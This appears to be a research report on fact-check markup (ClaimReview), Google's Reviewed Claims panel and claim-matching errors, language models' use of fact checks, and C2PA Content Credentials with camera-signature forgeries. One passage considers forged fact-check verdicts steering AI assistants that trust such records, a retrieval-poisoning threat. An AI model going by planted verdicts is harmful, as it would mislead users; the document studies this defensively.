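Google rarely said how many people saw the results. Mantzarlis (2019), in *How we highlight fact checks in Search and Google News*, reported that fact checks appeared more than 11 million times a day in Search globally and in Google News in five countries. That is roughly 4 billion impressions a year, counting each time a fact check was on the page, whether or not anyone read it. Google later reported 120 million views across European Union member states in the first half of 2024, in its reporting to the EU. That is roughly one view for every four of the EU's 450 million or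 so residents over six months. The two figures cover different places and products, so they can't show whether use was rising or falling.

Fewer new fact checks may be published, because fact-checkers are losing money and staff. Ryan counted 437 active projects in June 2026, down from 441 at the end of 2025. During 2025, ten projects started and more than 30 stopped. In the IFCN's survey for that year, 76% of organisations called their finances vulnerable or in crisis.

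### Abuse of the markup

Documented cases of bad actors using ClaimReview are hard to find, while people imitating fact-checkers are much easier to find. Russia's Global Fact-Checking Network, which the state news agency TASS helped to found, has a name very like that of the IFCN and presents Kremlin-friendly arguments as fact checks. But such a site misleads readers through its name and style, and could do so without any markup. Google suspended its Reviewed Claims panel because its own software was unreliable at matching fact checks to publishers, as Poynter's *Google suspends fact checking feature over quality concerns* reports, and that case involved no abuse by publishers.

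The lack of known abuse may mean that Google's rules worked, or that abuse was not worth the trouble, since Google says the markup affected neither a page's ranking nor its traffic. People may also have misused the markup without anyone noticing. The September 2020 rules look like responses to particular tricks, but they could equally have been precautions.

A patient operator could have met most of the formal rules. The Kalamazoo Beacon, the anonymous site whose stories were all about one Democratic candidate, could have published a series of accurate fact checks, all of false statements by that candidate's opponent, with a contact address for corrections. Every record would have matched its article, and every claim it checked would have come from someone else. Google could have kept the site out only by recognising that it was misrepresenting itself or judging that it lacked authority.

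People would have a much stronger incentive to forge verdicts if AI assistants began to trust the records. A forged verdict could then decide an assistant's answer, whereas in Google's results it could only add a few words beneath a link. The few recorded cases of abuse under Google are therefore weak evidence that people wouldn't abuse the markup if assistants trusted it.

### The withdrawal in June 2025

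On 12 June 2025, Google (2025) announced that it would phase out ClaimReview in Search, along with six other types of structured data, including those for vehicle listings and estimated salaries. It said its analysis had found that these types were "not commonly used in Search" and that their displays no longer gave users significant extra value. The change would not affect ranking. In September, Google also removed ClaimReview from its testing tool and from the reports it gives site owners.

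A Google spokesperson told the IFCN that this was a "minor cleanup" affecting a very small percentage of results, and that tests had shown no effect on traffic to the pages. Google did not publish the tests.

Google gave fact-checkers no warning. Full Fact argued in *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) that its work would now be mixed in with results from less careful sites and pushed down the page by AI Overviews. It did not know why Google had acted, but pointed to the race to build AI products and pressure from the US administration to weaken moderation as possible reasons. Full Fact also disclosed that Google's charitable arm had funded its software from 2019 to 2025. In October, Full Fact (2025) announced that Google had ended its support, which had been worth more than £1 million the year before.

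Clara Jiménez Cruz of the Spanish fact-checker Maldita objected that Google had neither consulted nor informed the organisations that had given it their fact checks for free. *Google kills the fact-checking snippet* (aramzs, 2025) also quotes her complaint that the company had not shared the data behind its decision.

Two people involved in ClaimReview early on were more hopeful. Glenn Kessler, who then wrote *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column and had helped develop the idea in 2015, was sorry to see Google drop it but hoped it would prove useful for generative AI. Bill Adair, director of the Duke Reporters' Lab, urged fact-checkers to keep marking up their articles so that the markup could inform AI search and technology companies would not hold the only database of their work. Kessler took a buyout that July, and the *Post* then ended the column.

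Alexios Mantzarlis, who had published Google's impression figures in 2019, had left the company by then and was writing for the newsletter Indicator. In an article excerpted in beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview*, he argued that search based on language models had made the change inevitable in some ways, because Google no longer needed someone to label the claim and the verdict. But he noted that Google had repeatedly presented ClaimReview as the centre of its commitment to fact-checkers, and had announced no replacement suited to AI.

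Google's finding about traffic may well be right, but it doesn't show whether the display was useful. The display put the verdict on the results page, so readers could learn that a claim was false without clicking, a benefit that clicks can't measure. A better test would have been to compare what searchers believed after seeing the results with and without the verdict.

Full Fact soon found a sign that Google was presenting its fact checks less clearly. In September 2025 it checked the claim that police had put attendance at the "Unite the Kingdom" rally in London at three million. The police estimate was between 110,000 and 150,000. For one search, Google described the fact check with text from deep within the page, which made the march seem to be about the Iraq war and to have drawn more than a million people.

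Full Fact then surveyed how its recent fact checks appeared in Google. *Google Search is vandalising the internet. Here’s how* (2025) reports that 10 to 15% of the searches produced descriptions suggesting that Full Fact had reached the opposite verdict. Full Fact called the survey small and did not give the number of searches. It also had no comparable figure from before June, so the survey cannot show that the withdrawal caused the errors. Google replied that it uses such cases to improve its features.

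A fact check has to repeat a false claim to refute it, so software that extracts a single passage may take the claim without the refutation. An AI assistant that retrieves passages can make the same mistake. A ClaimReview record keeps the claim and the verdict together, which would help an assistant if it received the record.

### Whether AI systems use the records

There is little evidence that AI assistants use ClaimReview when they answer questions. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Mastering automated fact-checking*, a guide for journalists, says AI assistants are more likely to prioritise findings that carry the markup, but it reports no test of this. Publishers usually write ClaimReview in JSON-LD, which assistants ignored in the experiments with hidden codes.

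AI assistants do use fact-checkers' articles. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker, counted how often Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, mentioned it around the war that began when the US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* reports three mentions on the day before the attack, 147 on the day of the attack and 214 the day after. By the ceasefire on 8 April, Grok had mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages.

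Many of these replies concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Some posts claimed that footage of the strike came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited that finding. At other times, Grok failed to recognise manipulated images.

This is good evidence that a small fact-checker can reach people through an AI assistant, but it doesn't show that markup played a part. Factnameh published its findings as ordinary articles and on social media, and other news organisations cited them, so Grok had several ways to find them without reading a ClaimReview record. Mentions also rose as soon as the war started, when many more people were asking Grok about Iran. Factnameh is also the only Persian-language signatory to the IFCN's code, so it probably had few competitors on many of these topics.

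ASL19 recommends ClaimReview to fact-checkers, but it did not compare articles with and without the markup. Factnameh could test this by adding the markup to a random half of its new fact checks and counting how often Grok cites each half. It would also need to keep the visible text of the two halves similar, because a clear statement of the claim and verdict may help an assistant whether or not the markup repeats it.

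In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes an AI agent he built to check photographs circulating on X. In a run of 82 photographs, many of its checks relied on older fact-checking work, and in some cases the same picture had been debunked ten years earlier. An agent like this depends on fact-checkers' past articles, but it can find them with an ordinary search.

Some fact-checkers block AI companies' crawlers from those articles. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 14.6% of organisations said they blocked AI crawlers, 62.8% said they did not and 22.6% were unsure. A year earlier, 11.5% had reported restrictions. In 2025, 2.9% of the organisations surveyed, or about four, had signed a formal agreement with an AI company.

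A crawler that respects a publisher's block gets neither the article nor the markup embedded in it. But if the publisher also submitted the claim and verdict through Google's form, an AI company can still get them from the public Data Commons feed.

Researchers are the clearest users of the records today. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), like *VeriTaS*, drew on ClaimReview data, which it obtained through Google's programming interface. The pipeline also collected the full articles, using methods adapted to each site because fact-checkers present and structure their content differently. Researchers downloaded the Duke Reporters' Lab's own dataset more than 300 times in its first six months, and some planned to use it to test how well language models check facts. Such work may improve future models, but it doesn't mean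 that assistants look up these records when they answer questions.

The tools for looking up fact-check records remained available after Search stopped displaying the records. Google told Indicator in 2025 that it would keep Fact Check Explorer. In January 2026, Data Commons' *Fact Checks* still offered its feed and an archive of older records for download. In August, Google's *Fact Check Tools API* still let developers search the Explorer's results and add or edit records for their own sites. In October, the Google News Initiative still listed *Google Fact Check Tools* among its training courses. These pages don't show how many new records the tools are receiving.

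An assistant that searched the Explorer would often find nothing. *Are Fact-Checking Tools Reliable?* (2024) searched it for 1,000 false claims about COVID-19, and 84.2% of the searches returned no fact check. That test is now old, and it can't distinguish claims nobody had checked from claims the search failed to match. But COVID-19 was among the most checked subjects of its time, so coverage is unlikely to be better for more obscure subjects, such as a small town's water supply.

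It is also unclear how carefully Google still vets what goes into the Explorer. Its help page says that fact checks must meet the same requirements as they did for Search, but Google lost one of its main reasons to enforce those requirements when the Search feature ended. An AI company that relied on the Explorer would need to find out whether Google still enforces them.

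## Google's Reviewed Claims panel and the problem of matching claims

A ClaimReview record covers one claim on one fact-checker's page. To use it against a falsehood on another page, software has to recognise that the page makes the same claim, a step called claim matching. Google tried this publicly from November 2017 to January 2018 with a feature called Reviewed Claims, but withdrew it after wrongly attributing a statement to a publisher.

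### What the panel showed

When someone searched for a news publisher by name, Google could show a box of facts about it, the Knowledge Panel, beside the results. *Learn more about publishers on Google* (Zhou, 2017) announced that the panel would also list the topics the publisher usually covered, its major awards, and claims it had made that third parties had reviewed. Readers had to click a tab to see the reviewed claims. Each entry gave the claim, the publisher as its source, and a fact-checker's verdict, with links to the fact check and to the publisher's article.

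Google's *Learn about a news publisher* said that the Reviewed Claims tab appeared when authoritative fact-checkers had reviewed a significant amount of a publisher's recent content. It added that the tab did not imply a problem with accuracy, since the fact-checkers might have found every claim true. Few readers would have understood this from a list of verdicts under a publisher's name. Publishers could not opt out, and Google advised those who disagreed with an entry to contact the fact-checker or send feedback.

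On 9 January 2018 The Daily Caller, a conservative news site, complained in *Google’s New Fact-Check Feature Almost Exclusively Targets Conservative Sites* (Lieberman, 2018) that the panel was partisan and attributed claims to sites that had never made them. Google suspended the panel ten days later. The company told Poynter that the complaint and feedback from other users had both contributed to the decision, and that it hoped to improve the panel and relaunch it. The panel had still not returned by April 2019, when *The Challenges of Algorithmically Assigning Fact-checks* (Lurie, 2019) examined what had gone wrong.

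### The audit

The best record of the panel comes from *‘Highly Partisan’ and ‘Blatantly Wrong’* by Lurie and Mustafaraj, who happened to be collecting Google's results for news publishers in January 2018. They had combined several lists of partisan or unreliable American sites into one list of 1,150 domains, and searched for each domain name without its ending ("dailycaller", for example). The publisher's own site came first in 569 of these searches, and 59 of those publishers had a Reviewed Claims tab.

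The 59 tabs contained 221 fact checks, or 171 without repeats. Ten organisations wrote them, but Snopes wrote 113 of the 171, about two thirds. Twenty-two publishers had one entry and eleven had ten.

Lurie and Mustafaraj then checked whether the fact checks that Google had attached to each publisher referred to that publisher. In 128 of the 221 cases (58%), neither the text nor the markup of the fact check mentioned the publisher or linked to its article. Google's software must have made the connection, which Google's public documentation did not disclose. Google's advice to complain to the fact-checker was misleading in these cases, because the fact-checker had not referred to the publisher.

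Some of the 128 entries may still be correct, because the same false story often runs on dozens of sites and fact-checkers rarely list them all. In the thesis, which used a slightly different count, Lurie read 118 of the software's matches and judged 93 relevant and 25 (21%) irrelevant. This is one person's rough estimate, and Lurie was confident about only three of the rejections. Three students then judged 30 of the hardest cases, and at least two of them rejected the match in 16.

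### Who said that Mueller's staff were all Clinton supporters?

In 2017 the special counsel Robert Mueller was investigating Russian influence on the 2016 presidential election. The Daily Caller reported that Mueller had hired a donor to Hillary Clinton, who had lost that election to Donald Trump. The article listed other members of the team who had given money to Democrats, and quoted the Republican politician Newt Gingrich questioning the investigation's independence.

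*The Washington Post* had checked Trump's statement about the investigation that "The people that have been hired are all Hillary Clinton supporters" and given it three Pinocchios, a poor rating. Google's panel showed the statement, with the *Post*'s verdict, as a claim by The Daily Caller. A *Post* spokeswoman said that the paper had clearly labelled the source and that its fact check neither mentioned nor linked to The Daily Caller. Google removed the entry and told Poynter that bugs in the algorithm had caused the mistake.

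Lurie and Mustafaraj use the case to ask what makes a fact check relevant to an article, including whether the article has to contain the original statement word for word. Designers of matching systems assume that it does not. They have to, because otherwise a site could escape a fact check by rephrasing the claim.

It is harder to say whether the article has to make the rated claim at all, even in different words. The Daily Caller thought it did, and that is surely right if the panel names a publisher as the source of the claim. "Mueller hired a Clinton donor" can be true even when "everyone Mueller hired supports Clinton" is false.

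Lurie and Mustafaraj also ask whether it is enough for a fact check to supply context that a misleading article lacks. The *Post*'s article went well beyond Trump's sentence and explained why lawyers' donations are not evidence of bias in such an investigation. The Daily Caller's article relied on the assumption that they are, so someone who had just read it would have learned something from the *Post*'s. The match was therefore reasonable as a suggestion for further reading, but Google presented it as an accusation, which was false.

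How well a fact-check matches a story also depends on which sentence the fact-checker puts in the markup. If the *Post* had marked up "Donations to Democrats make Mueller's lawyers biased", its fact-check would have matched the Daily Caller's story much better.

The Federalist, another conservative site, objected to a fact check of a claim it said it had never made. It had once mentioned, in a single sentence, a woman's allegation that Bill Clinton raped her at Oxford, and Google attached a Snopes check of whether Oxford had expelled Clinton over the allegation. Lurie showed a match involving this Snopes check to the three students and to ten paid crowd workers. None of the students thought the match relevant, but all ten crowd workers did. Google had relied on crowd workers' judgements to develop its matching system, which may help explain why the system accepted such loose matches.

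### How the software matched claims

Google never published the panel's code. Lurie argues that it probably used the method in *Relevant Document Discovery for Fact-Checking Articles*, a 2018 paper by Google researchers that doesn't name the panel. Slides by the head of Google Research in New York, Cortes, in *Building Trust and Fighting Misinformation*, support this by presenting the method alongside the panel. It starts from a fact check and works outwards:

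1. The software runs a series of Google searches built from the fact check's title, its claim, the names in both, and the 50 queries that most often led people to it. It keeps the top 100 results of each search, which gives about 2,400 candidate pages per fact check. In a test, this found 80% of the supporting pages that human searchers had found.
2. A classifier, a program trained to sort items into categories, decides which candidates address the claim. It compares names, wording and publication dates. It agreed with crowd workers 81.7% of the time, on a sample where always giving the same answer would have scored 50%.
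3. A second classifier looks for phrases such as "hoax", "not true" and "no evidence", and removes pages that contradict the claim. It was right 91.6% of the time.
4. For the panel, Google would then have grouped the remaining pages by publisher and shown the claim and verdict under the publisher's name.

Much of the second step relies on cosine similarity, a standard way to compare texts. The software turns each text into a list of numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the lists:

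cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cortes's slides contrast "Swedes invaded Denmark yesterday" with "Swedish birds migrated to Denmark yesterday". If the software recognises the names Sweden and Denmark in each sentence with full confidence, both sentences become the list (1, 1), and their similarity is (1 + 1) / (√2 × √2) = 1, the highest possible score. Comparing all the words gives a lower score. The sentences have four and six words and share only two, so they score 2 / √(4 × 6), or about 0.41. But "Swedish troops attacked Denmark on Monday", which repeats the original claim, shares only one word with it and scores about 0.20, lower than the sentence about birds.

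Google's classifier combined many such comparisons and so did better than any one of them. But Cortes lists "small but crucial differences" between claims among the problems with the panel. Trump's sentence and the Daily Caller's article both mentioned Mueller, Clinton and the hiring of staff, and differed mainly in the word "all".

Publication dates should have helped Google match fact checks to articles, because pages published within a few days of a fact check are more likely to be relevant to it. But in a follow-up article by Lieberman, The Federalist's co-founder complained that Google had matched one of the site's climate articles to a check of something a CNN contributor said nearly three years after the article was published.

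Lurie points out that in the third step, the software treated a relevant page as supporting the claim unless it found signs of contradiction. An article that reported a related fact without using any of the warning phrases could therefore wrongly be counted as a source of the claim.

ClaimReview's field for the source of a claim rarely named a news publisher. Lurie collected 7,063 Snopes records and found that only 1,297 had a name in this field, and in 1,190 of those the name was "Multiple Sources". PolitiFact always filled in the field, usually with a politician's name. Of the 404 sources that PolitiFact named more than once, 28 were news publishers. If Google had shown only the fact checks whose markup named the publisher, most tabs would have been empty or nearly empty.

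The markup in the Mueller case was correct. The *Post* had examined a real statement, named its source and given a verdict. A digital signature on the record would also have been valid, but it would not have prevented the error, which was in the link that Google's software added afterwards. Google could have avoided the false accusation by keeping the record's fields together, showing the claim as Trump's and describing the fact check as related to the article.

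Google could also have paid people to check the matches. Lurie's wider collection covered about 8,000 publishers and included only these 59 tabs, so this would have been little work.

### The charge of political bias

The raw counts seem to support the Daily Caller. Of the 59 publishers with a tab, 31 leaned right, 14 leaned left, and 14 were conspiracy, pseudoscience or fake-news sites. The right-leaning sites also had more entries on average, with a total of 121 fact checks compared with 36 for the left-leaning sites. Vox, Slate, Mother Jones and several other well-known left-leaning publications had no tab.

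But Lurie's lists contained far more right-leaning sites than left-leaning ones. Tabs appeared for 31 of 490 right-leaning sites (6.3%) and 14 of 177 left-leaning ones (7.9%), so a left-leaning site was, if anything, slightly more likely to have one. Several major conservative publications, including National Review and the Washington Examiner, did not have a tab, and neither did the conspiracy site Infowars.

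Google told Poynter that whether the tab appeared depended on the ratio of fact checks to everything a site published. Gizmodo's *Why Google’s Half-Assed Fact-Checking Widget Was Destined to Piss Off Conservatives* reported the same, citing an anonymous source, and noted that *The New York Times* had been publishing roughly 150 articles a day. A small site needed far fewer fact checks to reach the same ratio. Fact checks counted equally whether they rated a claim true or false.

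A neutral rule can produce lopsided results if its inputs are lopsided. According to one of Cortes's slides, fact-checking was "primarily done on one side of political spectrum", but the slide doesn't specify which side or why. The audit can't show whether fact-checkers chose their targets unfairly or one side made more false claims that were worth checking. It also covered mainly partisan and unreliable sites, so it provides little evidence of how Google treated mainstream ones, and it did not report whether mistaken matches were more common on the right.

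Lurie and Mustafaraj found no evidence that Google was trying to target conservatives. They were also dissatisfied with Google's explanation that there was a bug, because the company had not explained how it chose publishers or fact checks. Publishers could not tell a matching error from a political decision, and many assumed the decision was political.

Some of the anger was directed at fact-checkers, especially Snopes, PolitiFact and Climate Feedback. In April 2019 a Snopes executive announced that Snopes had removed ClaimReview from its site, and urged other fact-checkers to do the same until Google paid for the content or proved that the markup worked.

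### Matching by today's language models

A language model can take account of a word like "all", which counting shared names cannot do. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Stanford, gives some idea of how much better models are at matching, although it was designed to test fact-checking as a whole. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had checked since 2007. The models had to reproduce PolitiFact's rating, one of six from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that they lacked enough information.

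Each model first rated the claim based only on its text and who made it, though models with web search could also search the web. Each model then rated the claim again with six summaries of PolitiFact articles, which software had picked from a database of 24,451 as the closest to the claim. GPT-3.5 had written the summaries, and each ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The table shows how often some of the models gave the same rating as PolitiFact.

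| Model | Without summaries | With six summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B (small) | 20% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 29% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31% | 85% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini Search | 61% | 84% |
| GPT-4o Search | 77% | 92% |

The study reports an average improvement of 233% in macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly applied ratings and gives all six ratings equal weight. The average is high mainly because most of the models started with no evidence. OpenAI's two search models improved by only 21% and 42% because they could already find PolitiFact's work. Without the summaries, they linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% and 44% of their answers. The Gemini models with search hardly ever cited a page and gained about as much from the summaries as models without search.

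DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models mostly lack the right information rather than the ability to reason about it. But the summaries included the verdicts, so a model could score well by recognising the right summary and copying the verdict at the end. The high scores are therefore better evidence that models can match a claim to its fact check than that they can check facts.

The matching task was also much easier than Google's. Every test claim came from PolitiFact's own archive, and the database almost always contained a check of the same claim. The right summary was among the six for 98% of the claims, usually ranked first. An assistant's users phrase claims in their own words and often ask about things that nobody has checked. The closest fact check may then be about a similar but different claim, as happened with the Daily Caller.

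The models did worst in the study's few cases where the right summary was missing. The researchers had told them to answer "not enough information" if none of the summaries was relevant, but in these cases the models often gave a rating anyway. They also often gave the "not enough information" answer by mistake, in cases where the right summary was present.

The database held only genuine PolitiFact articles, so the results don't show what a model would do with a forged verdict. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be better at recognising when a fact check doesn't match the claim. Researchers could test this by removing the matching summary for every claim and keeping those for similar claims. Any rating that relied on one of the remaining summaries would then be based on a false match.

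## Content Credentials in news pictures

ClaimReview records are unsigned, but the news industry has begun signing pictures. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in February 2021, and C2PA released the first full version of its standard in January 2022. Content Credentials, the signed histories that some cameras attach to photographs, follow this standard. It also covers video, sound and documents, though signing the text of an article raises other problems.

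### What the camera signs

Suppose a photographer for the *Northport Gazette* takes a picture of a technician filling a sample bottle at the waterworks. Under the technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, a camera that supports the standard then does the following:

1. It writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the picture. They might give the camera's model and the time, and include a thumbnail.
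2. It computes a hash of the picture file, the same kind of fingerprint as in the example of the signed article, and stores it as another assertion. The hash skips the part of the file where the finished record will go.
3. It lists the assertions in a claim, with a hash of each one. (A claim in C2PA's sense is just this list, and has nothing to do with the claims that fact-checkers examine.)
4. It signs the claim with a secret key stored in the camera, and attaches the certificate for that key.
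5. It packs the assertions, the claim and the signature into a manifest, and embeds the manifest in the JPEG file.

Altering the picture breaks its match with the hash from step 2. Replacing that hash breaks the match with the claim, and rewriting the claim breaks the signature. But a forger can delete the whole manifest, which leaves an ordinary unsigned picture.

Back at the office, an editor crops the picture and brightens it. If the editing software supports C2PA, it adds a second manifest that lists the changes and refers to the camera's version as an "ingredient". In simplified form, the file now contains this:

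```
Manifest 2, signed by the editing software
  Actions: opened, cropped, brightened
  Ingredient: the camera's picture, with manifest 1
  Hash of the edited picture: 5d90...
  Claim: a list of the items above, with a hash of each
  Signature and certificate

Manifest 1, signed by the camera
  Device: make and model
  Time: 2 March 2026, 10:14
  Thumbnail of the original picture
  Hash of the original picture: a31f...
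  Claim: a list of the items above, with a hash of each
  Signature and certificate
```

A checking program starts with the newest manifest, because only its hash can match the current picture. The program can still check the camera's signature on manifest 1, but not the camera's hash, because the original picture is no longer in the file. The editing software therefore has to check that hash when it opens the original. A reader can see what the crop removed by looking at the signed thumbnail.

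The hash may not cover the caption. Since version 2.2 (May 2025), the standard has allowed signing software to leave a file's older metadata sections, where photographers usually store captions, out of the hash. If the *Gazette*'s software used this option, someone could change "Water passes lead test" to "Water fails lead test" in the caption field without breaking the signature.

A manifest can pass the check at three levels. It is well-formed if its structure follows the rules, valid if its hashes and signatures also match, and trusted if the certificate's issuer is also on the checker's trust list. C2PA keeps its own trust list, and in June 2025 it opened a conformance programme to test products. Andy Parsons of Adobe said at a summit in Toronto in April 2026 that only cameras and programs that pass can get certificates leading to that list, according to a report by the International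 Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for the news industry. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, complained in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* that as of July 2025 C2PA had published very little about the tests or who managed the list.

These certificates identify the camera or the program, not the newspaper. C2PA removed the identities of people and organisations from the core standard in version 2.0, and according to the slides in IPTC's *Preserving Media Provenance Metadata with C2PA* (2025), the standard alone no longer covers creators or publishers. A "trusted" picture on the *Gazette*'s website might therefore prove only that a certain photo-editing program produced the file. To add its name, the paper needs an identity assertion and a certificate such as those for publishers on IPTC's verified list. A separate body, the Creator Assertions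 Working Group, defines the identity assertion as an extension to the standard.

### From the camera to the website

The *Gazette*'s picture has a complete record when the editor finishes editing it, but several more programs will process the file before a reader sees it.

Photoshop supports C2PA, but a photo editor that doesn't may drop the manifest, or keep the old one after changing the picture, so that the hash no longer matches. Video has the same problem. Kodera (2026) reports in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, an article for the Japanese site ITmedia, that Adobe Premiere supports the standard but specialised news editing software does not.

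The picture then goes into the newsroom's archive. CBC/Radio-Canada, the Canadian public broadcaster, has mapped how its own photographs move from camera to website. Armstrong (2025) reported that credentials and other metadata often lost information or failed verification after a picture passed through the archive or went onto the web. Many of the signing steps also took considerable manual work.

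Next, the publishing system makes smaller copies for phones, and a content delivery network, a company whose servers send the site's files to readers, may compress them again. Each step changes the file, so the old hash no longer matches, and the software must sign the new version for its credentials to be valid. Most publishing software removes the metadata instead. The blog post *C2PA Investigations* (2025) describes a photograph of a shop front whose small version has no credentials, while the larger version that opens with a click still has them. One large delivery network has adopted C2PA, but the World Privacy Forum reports that the network discards existing credentials if the customer has the relevant setting turned off.

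Even if the *Gazette* gets all of this right, sharing a picture may strip its record. Goedecke, a blogger, reports sending a signed image as a Facebook message, downloading it again and finding the manifest gone.

C2PA has a way to recover lost manifests. The *Gazette* can keep a copy of the manifest in an online repository and link it to the picture with an invisible watermark, which survives many changes to the file, or with a fingerprint computed from what the picture looks like. Unlike hashes, these fingerprints are similar for similar pictures. A reader's program can read the watermark or compute the fingerprint, then use it to look up the manifest in the repository.

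A recovered manifest is weaker evidence than an embedded one. Its hash matches the *Gazette*'s original file, not the shrunken copy, so the program can't tell whether someone has altered the picture. If a forger changed only the label on the sample bottle, the fingerprint might still match, and the program would link the false picture to the *Gazette*'s genuine record. Someone would have to compare the copy with the signed thumbnail to notice the change. The World Privacy Forum adds that repeated compression can stop a fingerprint from matching, and that it is unclear who would run the repositories and pay for them.

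### How many news pictures have credentials

IPTC's Metawatch scans pictures on major news sites around the world every month. For the scan of 1 July 2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* shows manifests on 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. Thirteen passed the check. One had an expired certificate, and the other failed because something, probably a delivery network, had changed the file after signing.

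Four of the 15 images came from IPTC's own website. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design service Canva two. No camera maker had signed any of them, although an image signed by Adobe could also have contained an earlier manifest from a camera. OpenAI's signature suggests that a picture was generated or edited with AI, so credentials on news sites were probably attached to AI images at least as often as to photographs.

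The share has since grown. IPTC's *Metawatch* run of 1 November found manifests on about 40 (0.54%) of 7,350 images from 477 sites in 122 countries. Only 9.9% of the images had any ordinary IPTC metadata, such as a credit or caption. So the shortage of credentials partly reflects an older problem, which is that publishers and delivery networks often strip metadata before readers see the picture, as IPTC's *About Metawatch* explains.

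Some broadcasters routinely sign their work. France Télévisions has signed its midday and evening bulletins every day since September 2025, and IPTC believes it was the first news provider to do this with its daily output. The broadcaster posts the signed files on a special page of its website. IPTC also reported on a summit that the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union hosted in Tokyo on 13 October 2026. Ukraine's public broadcaster explained there why it signs its journalism, and a Japanese broadcaster said it had used C2PA in production for a year. But Kodera points out that Japanese broadcasters can't yet send the record over the air with the programme. Three of the five tasks Kodera lists for newsrooms aim to prevent the loss of credentials: auditing what the publishing system keeps, requiring C2PA support from suppliers, and measuring how many credentials survive.

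The British government began a trial on 6 October 2026. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* says the government would sign some of its digital content over the following weeks so that people could check whether it was official. It directs them to free checking tools such as Adobe's Inspect. These tools may suit a journalist with a suspicious picture, but few people scrolling through a feed will stop to use them.

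Corporate support for the standard looks much stronger than its use on news sites. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined C2PA's steering committee in 2024, and TikTok, already an ordinary member, joined the committee in July 2026. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, from the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, puts the group's membership at more than 6,000 and highlights the addition of credentials to Google's Pixel 10 phone and a Sony video camera. Membership costs little compared with rebuilding a publishing system, so it is a poor guide to how many readers can see a credential.

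### Why everyone waited for everyone else

In 2025, a writer for the photography site PetaPixel asked every camera maker why credentials were taking so long. The resulting article, *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*, reports that camera makers were waiting for news publishers to use the system, while publishers were waiting for more cameras to support it. A new browser extension that displayed credentials had prompted the article. After two weeks, the writer found the extension mostly useless because almost no photograph online had credentials.

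Camera makers and publishers both had reason to delay adopting Content Credentials. A camera maker has to pay for secure keys and certificates before any customer can benefit, and existing cameras are hard to change. Pennington (2025) quotes an engineer's complaint that a camera is fixed hardware and is updated much less often than a phone, although Sony did add C2PA to some of its Alpha cameras through an update. A publisher has to change its editing, archive and web software, and gains little if the photographs arrive unsigned.

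Publishers also depend on social platforms to keep a picture's credentials and show them. IPTC's *What is Media Provenance?* lists among the main benefits proof that a picture came from a particular publisher wherever people find it, which requires the platform's cooperation. Platforms gain little from displaying credentials while almost no pictures have them. Angela Pacienza, executive editor of *The Globe and Mail*, told the Toronto summit: "Big tech is not going to help us – we have to help ourselves."

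Companies that make AI images had less reason to wait. They control the process up to the download, so they can sign every picture automatically, and regulators were pressing them to label their output. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones similarly added credentials only to pictures with AI edits. But as Goedecke argues, signing AI images while leaving photographs unsigned doesn't help people identify AI images, because anyone can strip the signature and pass the image off as an ordinary photograph. A missing signature would be suspicious only if nearly every camera and phone signed its pictures.

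### Two forged camera pictures

Even a trusted camera signature can be wrong about where a picture came from. Nikon's firmware 2.00 for the Z6 III camera, released on 27 August 2025, introduced a C2PA signing service aimed mainly at media organisations and creators who needed a high level of trust. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken.

Horshack had two Z6 III cameras and had turned on signing in only one. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes what he did:

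1. With the camera that did not sign, he photographed a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!"
2. He moved the memory card to the signing camera and selected its multiple exposure mode, which merges several shots into one.
3. He chose the picture on the card as the first exposure, and took the second with the lens cap on.

He had set the camera to keep the brighter of the two exposures at each point. The second exposure was black, so the result was the picture from the card. The camera signed it, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's checking site accepted it as a genuine Nikon photograph.

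Horshack exploited an error in what the camera would sign, without breaking any of the cryptography. The signature was real, the hash matched and the certificate belonged to the camera.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Horshack then converted an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane into Nikon's raw file format and used the same method to make the camera sign an exact digital copy of it. Nikon later revoked every certificate it had issued for the service, which also invalidated the credentials on its customers' genuine photographs.

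Revocation did not fully solve the problem. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, a camera could keep signing as long as its owner did not connect it to Nikon's online service. The available checking tools also accepted the forgeries unless the user turned on a check for revoked certificates. Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, a widely used checking program, to turn that check on by default, a change Nikon could not make itself.

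An earlier forgery involving Leica exposed a different weakness. Leica's M11-P was the first camera with built-in Content Credentials. Soon after its launch in 2023, a technology writer made his or her own certificate in the name "Leica Camera AG", copied the metadata from a real M11-P photograph, and used c2patool to sign a picture from a toy Game Boy Camera. Adobe's checking website displayed the result as a Leica photograph, with the company's logo. The website seems to have checked that the certificate contained the word "Leica", but not who had issued it.

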